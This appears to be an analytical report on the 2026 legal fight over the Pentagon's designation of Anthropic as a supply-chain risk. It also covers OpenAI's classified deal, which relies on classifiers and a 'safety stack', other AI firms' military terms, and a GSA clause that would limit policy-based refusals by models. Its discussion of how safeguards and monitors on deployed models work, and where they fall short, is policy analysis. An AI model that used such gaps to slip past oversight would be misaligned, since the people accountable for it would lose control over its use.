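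A court could later restore Anthropic's right to sell through the clouds, but it couldn't bring back customers who had meanwhile rebuilt their software around another model. By continuing to sell Claude, the cloud companies prevented most of that loss before any judge had ruled. They broke no formal order, because the formal papers never required what Hegseth had announced in his post. It is less clear how they would have responded to a formal order as broad as the post.

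Amazon could satisfy the Pentagon at little cost to its own business. A customer that replaces Claude with another model on Bedrock stays on Amazon's servers. Amazon loses its cut of the Claude sales but earns money from the replacement, while Anthropic loses the customer. As one of Anthropic's largest investors, Amazon had a reason to want the company to succeed, but this didn't require it to keep Claude in military work.

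Separating Pentagon work from other work is harder than the companies' position suggests. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude on Bedrock to write software, some for airlines and some for the air force. Amazon can see that the aircraft maker is using Claude, but it normally can't tell which project a prompt belongs to, since it keeps no prompts for most Claude models. The aircraft maker has to separate the two kinds of work itself. It may also have to decide what to do with code Claude wrote before the designation that is now part of a military product.

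### Which customers left

Defense contractors began reviewing their reliance on Anthropic soon after Hegseth's post, and many looked for ways to end it. Several law firms had sent clients alerts suggesting they reconsider their relationship with the company. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The associations said their members had no clear guidance on products containing work Claude had helped produce.

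The court record gives one specific example of lost business. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The designations didn't require the switch, but the agency's parent department had announced that it was disabling Claude in response to Trump's order, so the partner had good reason to expect trouble. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about what association with the company might mean for them, though that figure doesn't show how many left.

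Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total loss for 2026 would be several billion dollars. Anthropic had an interest in a high figure, and the measures never took full effect. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. The court gave this argument little weight because by then it had blocked the measures.

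The Pentagon is the clearest case of a customer leaving. It says it had moved most of its AI work to other models by June. It might have done much of this without the designation, since it was always free to choose another supplier.

### Why there were two cases

The two designations rest on different statutory powers, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law exclusively to the D.C. Circuit. The California case covered the § 3252 designation, the contractor ban and Trump's order to civilian agencies.

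The courts' early rulings differed. On 26 March, the California court issued a preliminary injunction that suspended all three measures before it but let the Pentagon stop using Claude by lawful means. On 8 April, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. As a result, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. The cloud companies had made a similar distinction a month earlier.

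The final rulings came in August and September.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
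| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, after the exclusion |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

### The California ruling: an adversary must intend harm

The California court read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks. Congress passed it out of concern that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. In 2012, the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in negotiations. The court reasoned that asking difficult questions or holding out for a contract term doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

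The court also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as hostile, Emil Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. These facts fit poorly with a finding that Anthropic might secretly sabotage national security systems. Officials could still have had a real concern about Claude in combat systems, since an agency can trust a supplier for some tasks and not for others.

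Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but he just asserted that none were available. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

The government made one argument that bears directly on resellers, which was that ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Pentagon could end its own contract with Anthropic and still find Claude inside a product from Palantir. The court replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts worth more than $45,000 with suppliers the government has barred. However, those rules exempt commercial products sold off the shelf, which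 might include the version of Claude that anyone can buy on a marketplace. The government's concern may therefore have been stronger than the court allowed. Even then, the Pentagon could have excluded Claude from its own work by adding a term to its contracts, without calling Anthropic an adversary.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling: intent does not matter

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a hostile supplier or a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. In the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product's design to deny some of its functions. The majority also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude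 would perform when needed.

The change in wording supports the majority. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and it replaced "subvert" with "manipulate". Legislators who repeat most of a definition but alter its key words usually intend to change its meaning. The D.C. Circuit accordingly said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law, and both courts could be right in how they read the statutes.

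Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and therefore covers only acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. On her reading, Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

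Her reading avoids the odd result of treating ordinary design choices like a spy's tampering. Every manufacturer shapes what its product can do. A truck maker that fits a speed limiter, for example, alters the design so as to deny a function, even if it prints the limit in the manual. Under the majority's definition, the truck maker would seem to pose the same kind of risk as a spy who tampers with the brakes, if the law covered trucks. The majority can reply that the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. But these requirements protect suppliers only if judges examine the findings closely. The majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining how each main contractor used Claude.

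The definition could also cover the cloud companies. Microsoft and Amazon are both legal persons, and both can deny a model's function to a government user. Microsoft's content filters on Azure Government block some prompts, and Amazon can suspend a Bedrock customer. Neither company has publicly fought the Pentagon over this, and Microsoft lets agencies apply for different filters. But a cloud company that enforced a rule the Pentagon disliked might now face the same legal argument as Anthropic.

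### The "kill switch" argument

Anthropic's main factual defense was that it has no remote "kill switch" or other access to Claude once the model is running on a Pentagon network. The California court thought this removed most of the government's case. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old ones. But the same reasoning applies to every developer. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, and no customer can fully inspect the result. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks describe frontier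 models in general. Anthropic stood out because it had refused a contract term and defended its refusal in public. The Pentagon could reasonably see the refusal as a sign that later versions might restrict the military further. Equally, a company that states its limits openly gives its customer useful warning, and a supplier planning to hide restrictions in its next model would have had more reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

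Openness also makes the Pentagon's own tests of each new version more useful, because evaluators who know what Anthropic wants to prevent can test for it.

### Speech and notice

The two courts disagreed more directly about the Constitution. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and in his memorandum, Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found it hadn't caused the exclusion.

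The majority relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a large contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" term. Henderson did not address the question of speech, because she had already concluded that the law didn't authorize the exclusion.

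Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority's account, because it suggests that accepting the term would have ended the dispute. The government weakened this account in the summer by telling the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. The court took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company.

The courts were also judging different acts. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the Securities and Exchange Commission had to remove Claude from its website or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The California court was reviewing those wider measures, which are the strongest evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, for which a business reason is more believable.

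The Pentagon had claimed that urgency allowed it to act without notifying Anthropic first and to hear its case afterwards. It sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, more than two weeks after the decision, and on 3 June it refused to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and failed. The California court thought an earlier hearing could have mattered because, before Hegseth committed himself publicly, Anthropic could quickly have corrected the belief that it had access to deployed models.

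### The appeals

The government has appealed the California injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The parties agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The California court refused to delay its final order by seven days, and the Ninth Circuit case was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

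On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, before either the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company accused the majority of giving the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and the California decision. Industry groups had already backed Anthropic in this court, including the four technology associations that filed TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026).

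Outside lawyers have given Anthropic some grounds for hope. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the record of Congress's debates points to a different kind of threat. Frazier concedes that such records don't settle what a law means, and many judges give them little weight when the text seems clear. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. Anthropic's rehearing request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

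A win for Anthropic would remove the remaining designation, but the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude or let its contractors use it on military projects. The win would mainly affect companies that do both military and civilian work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to do this, but for one with a few civilian uses of Claude, dropping it everywhere may well cost less than proving that none of its output ended up in Pentagon work.

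## OpenAI's classified deployment: keeping the model in the cloud as a safeguard

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, within hours of Hegseth's post against Anthropic. It said the agreement included the two limits Anthropic had fought for, plus a third, and that it could enforce them because its models would stay on cloud servers behind safety software that OpenAI ran itself. If so, OpenAI could still see how its models were used on classified networks and stop that use, neither of which Anthropic could do.

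OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

### The red lines and the contract

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", in line with the directive Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI published some of the clauses on 28 February, along with three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The red lines are OpenAI's own summary, and the published clauses are narrower.

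The weapons clause stops the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Pentagon directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" and that the government has called the term flexible. The clause may therefore forbid little beyond what the Pentagon already forbids itself.

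OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. But the published weapons clause gives a date only for the directive, which it cites in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The sentence on human control refers to whatever policy requires, without a date. No published part of the contract fixes this, though an unpublished part may.

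The surveillance clause improved after criticism. At first it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and tied this ban to a list of existing laws. Like Amodei, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that existing law lets agencies analyze purchased data with AI (Fortune, 2026). On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording that says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" and counts deliberate tracking with purchased personal data as surveillance.

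This commitment goes beyond a promise to obey the law. A Pentagon analyst who used purchased location records to list likely protesters would violate the commitment, but one who searched a large foreign dataset that happened to include Americans might not, because they wouldn't be surveilling Americans deliberately. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allowed such incidental surveillance.

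The two new clauses OpenAI quoted don't mention the exclusion of the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies. The Intercept (2026) observed that, without seeing the contract, outsiders couldn't tell whether the exclusion was binding. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied to one critic that she wasn't obligated to share contract language.

### How the cloud is supposed to enforce the limits

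OpenAI argues that the agreement can't produce a fully autonomous weapon because its models will stay in the cloud. It won't put them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. A drone that loses its radio link has to act on the software it carries, so OpenAI's model couldn't take over if the link failed.

Keeping the model on a server also lets OpenAI place classifiers between the model and the user, as part of what it calls a "safety stack". The system can block any request or answer that a classifier flags. OpenAI says it will run and update these classifiers, which will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

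OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of other developers, which it said had weakened their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair description of Claude Gov, whose monitoring software could score a prompt but not block it. But Claude also reached the Pentagon through cloud servers, including Amazon's, so cloud hosting alone doesn't distinguish the two deals. OpenAI's advantage depends on whether its classifiers can block requests and whether its staff can see what the classifiers find.

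### Targeting and surveillance from a data centre

A model on a server can be closely involved in an attack, as Claude's record shows. Claude is among the AI tools on Maven Smart System, which supported targeting in the Iran war, according to *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control over AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by ThePrint. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the war. Hegseth told Congress that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions.

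OpenAI's models could do the same work without breaking the published weapons clause, provided a person approved each strike. The clause doesn't specify how carefully that person must check. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds, because with less time they may approve whatever the machine proposes. Five seconds is very little time to check a building against intelligence reports, and a model in a data centre can produce targets much faster than that.

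OpenAI also goes too far in saying that a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment". Pilots already fly armed drones from other continents over satellite links, and software on a server could in principle send the same commands. Delays and jamming would make such a weapon a poor design against a capable enemy, but it could work against a weak one. OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers and the contract to prevent such a use.

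The military can also build autonomous weapons without a frontier language model. The Intercept cites an August New York Times report about fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. Keeping OpenAI's model off such drones stops OpenAI from taking part directly, which may matter a lot to its staff, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from using the drones.

OpenAI limited its role by task when it joined a bid in a Pentagon contest for drone software. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), it would translate voice commands into digital instructions but wouldn't control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. A limit of this kind would rule out using the model to draw up a target list, which cloud hosting allows.

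Cloud hosting offers no protection against surveillance, because surveillance is mostly done in data centres. A model can combine phone locations, purchases and social-media posts without leaving the server. OpenAI's limit on surveillance therefore depends entirely on its software, its staff and the contract.

### Who runs the classifiers on a secret network?

On 17 March, Reuters reported that OpenAI would sell its models to US defense and government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. If the classified service works like Bedrock, Amazon's cleared operators, rather than OpenAI, would run the classifiers that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI may have negotiated better access, but neither company has published the technical arrangement.

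Each classifier update would also need a controlled transfer into the network, and perhaps Pentagon testing like that for new versions of Claude. OpenAI could still improve its safeguards over time, but it probably couldn't respond to a new form of misuse within hours.

If a classifier flagged something, someone with the right clearance would have to investigate. That person could describe a secret operation only to OpenAI executives or lawyers who were cleared to hear about it, so the decision to object might fall to a few employees working alongside the customer. The unclassified GenAI.mil platform handled tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, according to the Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Classified use may be much smaller, but staff still couldn't read everything and would depend on software to choose what they looked at.

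The Intercept obtained the contract amendment of 27 February through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers will help government employees set up and use the system, and can be sent to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. An engineer posted there could learn far more about the model's use than Anthropic could from its check-ins with Palantir. But the engineer's job is to make the system useful to the command, so it would be awkward for the same person to police how the command uses it. OpenAI says its safety researchers will help improve the systems over time, which sounds more like periodic review than approval of individual requests.

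The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain who sees what, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent Google and xAI documents on classified networks.

Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether Claude had been used in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If OpenAI's system works as described, its cleared staff should be able to find out whether its model was used in such a strike, even if they can't tell the public.

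### When the model refuses a lawful order

Altman told employees on 27 February that if a model refused a task, the government wouldn't force OpenAI to make it comply, Fortune (2026) reported. At a later staff meeting, he said that operational decisions belonged to the government and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. Both statements can be true if OpenAI sets general limits on what its model will do and the Pentagon decides how to use the model within them.

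The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and the two will sometimes conflict. For example, a classifier could block an officer's lawful request for a ranked list of buildings to strike. The published clauses include no process for settling such a disagreement. OpenAI could adjust the classifier, or the officer could turn to another company's model. Altman warned in the same meeting that xAI could offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

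The Pentagon also tried to reduce refusals in advance. The contract document that both sides now call a draft described "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The classified amendment still has a heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

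Even if OpenAI's account is right, a model for military work has to refuse fewer requests than the consumer version. The Intercept asked for help prioritizing drone strikes from consumer ChatGPT, which refused. OpenAI has promised not to supply models with their "guardrails off", but it could keep that promise and still relax the guardrails considerably.

OpenAI's arrangement looks odd next to the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, because OpenAI says it will run and update software that can block requests on a working system. That is much closer to the interference Emil Michael feared than anything Anthropic could do. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" could cover OpenAI's classifiers too. For now, OpenAI is protected mainly by the Pentagon's willingness to accept its terms, and that willingness may not last if the software blocks a request during an operation.

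### The "safety theater" dispute

Amodei called the deal "80% safety theater" in a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. TechRadar reported that he argued OpenAI cared more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse, and that he questioned its acceptance of "all lawful use". Fortune (2026) dates the memo to Friday 27 February, so he apparently wrote it before OpenAI had published any of the contract. Fortune (2026) also reported that he apologized for the memo after it leaked, and that it drew criticism even from people who had broadly supported Anthropic.

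OpenAI publicly defended its agreement by saying it had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It said technical controls made its red lines easier to enforce than they would be through a usage policy alone. In September, spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross the red lines and that the signed agreement reflects those restrictions.

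Amodei's charge is strongest on weapons, because cloud hosting doesn't prevent a model from choosing targets and the published clause adds little to the Pentagon's own policy. The charge is weaker on surveillance, at least since 2 March, because the new wording restricts some legal uses of purchased data. Anthropic was also in a weak position to criticize OpenAI over enforcement, because it had relied on a contract term itself.

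Whether OpenAI's classifiers are a real safeguard depends on how they work and who can act on their warnings. The classifiers may not have existed in their final form when OpenAI signed the contract. On 2 March, Fortune described the technical safeguards as systems that OpenAI "plans to build".

### What the other companies accepted

xAI had agreed to classified use of its model, Grok, by 23 February, on the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Google followed on 27 April. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including those three, for "lawful operational use" on its secret and top-secret networks.

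| Company | Reported terms for classified work | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with three stated limits; OpenAI controls its safety systems | Selected clauses and a heavily redacted amendment |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | All lawful use | No contract for classified work |
| Google | All lawful use; Google adjusts safety filters at the government's request | No full contract; press reports of some wording |
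| Nvidia | No usage restrictions beyond US law | One unnamed person's account |
| Reflection AI | Lawful operational use | The Pentagon's announcement |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Lawful operational use | Announcements and company statements |

In its Pentagon deal, Google could have kept more technical control than OpenAI, because it owns both the model and a cloud to run it on, while OpenAI relies on other companies' servers. Instead, Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and its contract gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which relied partly on The Information. Owning the servers doesn't help a developer enforce safeguards that it has agreed to change on request.

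Google said it remained committed to the principle that AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* thought the contract's safeguards had no legal weight. More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter of protest.

Nvidia went further. According to ThePrint, a person familiar with its agreement told Bloomberg that the company would not use usage policies or licences to restrict the Pentagon beyond US law and the Constitution. The person also said the permitted work included developing autonomous weapons. The account mentions both Nvidia's models and their weights. If the Pentagon holds those weights, it can put a model on a drone, which OpenAI's agreement is meant to prevent.

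The three cloud companies host the models, while the developers' agreements determine how the Pentagon may use them, according to *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times report republished by the Miami Herald. People briefed on the negotiations told the Times that at least some companies had obtained safeguards like those Anthropic wanted. If so, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to how Anthropic wanted to word or enforce them. Warren asked for all eight contracts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic.

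### Have the safeguards ever stopped anything?

Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published a case in which a classifier blocked a request on a classified network, an OpenAI employee objected to a use, or OpenAI threatened to end the contract. This could mean that nobody has tried to cross a red line, that the safeguards missed an attempt, or that any incidents are secret.

The safeguards have also had little time to work. On 1 May, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's tools were still not deployed on classified defense networks, although the work was under way. Even for unclassified use, the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT to its approved tools only on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

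## The GSA contract clause: government terms that override a vendor's terms of service

The Pentagon negotiated its classified AI agreements with each company separately. Other agencies can order software from contracts that GSA has already signed, so GSA can change the terms for many of them by changing one clause. In 2026, GSA wrote three versions of clause 552.239-7001, which covers the government's use of large language models. The March draft would have overridden most of a developer's usage policy. The version that took effect on 19 October probably leaves the policy in force, but it limits who may look at how an agency uses the model.

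### How a developer's terms travel with the sale

GSA's main catalogue is the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-running contracts with agreed prices. Agencies buy from it by placing orders under these contracts. The seller is often a distributor, such as Carahsoft, rather than the software's maker. The distributor is then the prime contractor, which means it holds the contract with the government and is responsible for its suppliers.

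The maker's licence comes with the product. The law firm Wiley's March 2026 alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, described vendors' standard commercial terms as a usual part of schedule sales. These terms bind the agency, but they rank fairly low in the fixed order of precedence that decides which part of a contract applies when two conflict. A 2018 GSA rule put software licences fourth in that order, in which the description of what the agency is buying comes first.

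Federal rules also cancel some licence terms. A licence can't make an agency pay future fees, penalties or legal costs, or cover the supplier's losses, if that would break the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. An employee who clicks "I agree" doesn't bind the government to such a term. These rules protect the budget and don't cancel limits on what the software may be used for, so a developer's ban on surveillance could still apply after a schedule sale.

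### March: "any lawful Government purpose"

GSA published its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The Pentagon had adopted a similar standard for its own contracts in January.

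*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (Burr & Forman, 2026) presented the draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". However, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that GSA had first circulated a draft in January. The breakup came later, so it can't explain why GSA wanted a clause, though it may have influenced the wording of the licence.

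Under the clause, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or a service provider. GSA defined a service provider as any outside company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the system, which would cover both Amazon and Anthropic in a sale of Claude on Bedrock. Nobody had to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. Refusals trained into the model could therefore stay, while separate filters that enforced a company's own policy would have had to let the request through, giving developers another reason to train their rules into the model.

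GSA also placed the clause at the top of the order of precedence, above any conflicting policy or agreement of the contractor or service provider. The distributor was responsible for making sure that both Amazon and Anthropic complied.

The only way to restore a usage policy was for the parties to an individual order to agree to revise the paragraph that contained the licence and the rule on refusals. An agency with no interest in surveillance might have readily accepted Anthropic's ban. But Anthropic would have had to negotiate the change separately for each order, usually through a distributor that wanted to close the sale.

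### June: a narrower licence and four roles

The second draft appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 17 June. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), by the law firm Venable, quotes the new licence as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The licence also covered only the model's commercially available features "unless specified otherwise", which let an agency ask for more in a particular order.

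Lawyers disagreed about whether the ban on policy-based refusals remained. Letson and colleagues listed it among the unchanged provisions. The law firms Jenner & Block, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), and Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), reported that it had been removed. The second reading is probably right, because Venable's list of the rights in the June licence includes operating the model, letting contractors use it and connecting it to government systems, but nothing about refusals.

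The June draft also divided the supply chain into four roles, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer trains the model or makes it available. A system operator hosts and runs it. A system integrator configures it for a particular job, such as by writing its standing instructions. A service provider delivers the finished application to government users. Each role had its own flow-down clause, a set of terms that the prime contractor had to pass on to the company in that role. A company with several roles received a set for each. The prime contractor could either write these terms into its contracts or collect signed statements that the other companies had complied.

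In a sale of Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic would have been the developer and Amazon the operator. A distributor that only processed the order might have had no role of its own, but it would have had to get promises from two much larger companies.

This draft also required the contractor to give 30 days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model. FedRAMP normally lets a cloud provider add a model to an approved service and tell agencies afterwards, so the notice period would have slowed adoption considerably. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reached Amazon's GovCloud on the day of its release, but an agency under the June terms might have had to wait a month before its contractor could switch it to the new model.

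Jenner & Block noted that the June draft no longer let the parties revise the clause by agreement in each order. Any change now needed written authorization from the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government. Developers therefore had less room to negotiate data-handling rules than in March, even though the licence had become much milder.

### The version in force

At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an instruction to its buyers to use new text in place of the published rules. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the schedules on 6 November,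 according to Wiley's October alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The main differences outside the licence are these.

| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products and incidental use | When the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
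| Who else must comply | Every service provider | Companies in four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspending use | Until performance issues are fixed | Until performance issues are fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model | "Reasonable" costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

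The clause now overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-wrap terms, which a customer accepts by ticking a box, and browse-wrap terms, which a customer accepts by using the service. Bedrock's terms are partly browse-wrap, since anyone who uses a third-party model there agrees to the model developer's contract by doing so. The clause overrides a usage policy only where the policy contradicts it.

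That makes the licence's scope decisive, because a licence for any lawful purpose conflicts with almost every usage policy, while a narrow one conflicts with few. GSA very probably kept the June limit. Will's list of the changes GSA made after the summer's comments doesn't include a return to the March licence. Privacy advocates and procurement scholars also welcomed the final text, which they probably wouldn't have done if it had restored the most sweeping term in the first draft.

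The contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", increases its bias or makes its answers less accurate. Every GSA draft included a version of this duty. The March licence would have required companies to set aside their own policies while reporting any loosening of their safeguards. An agency can reasonably want both, though the combination looks odd. It may object to a developer's rule against surveillance and still want to know that a new version is easier to trick into leaking files.

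The reporting duty covers only those guardrail changes that weaken them. A developer that trained its next model to refuse more requests would have to report this only if the refusals counted as worse performance. An agency whose work had stopped because of the refusals would surely argue that they did.

GSA also strengthened its power to stop using a model. Both drafts let the government suspend use until the contractor fixed a performance problem, but it may now do so "at any time". In February, GSA removed Claude from its shared AI platform on the president's order, which a court later blocked. The new clause gives a contracting officer the right to suspend Claude without alleging any fault in it. Anthropic could still claim that an agency had used this right to punish its speech, but that would probably be harder to prove than it was in February, when officials announced their reasons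 on social media.

### An agency buys Claude through a distributor

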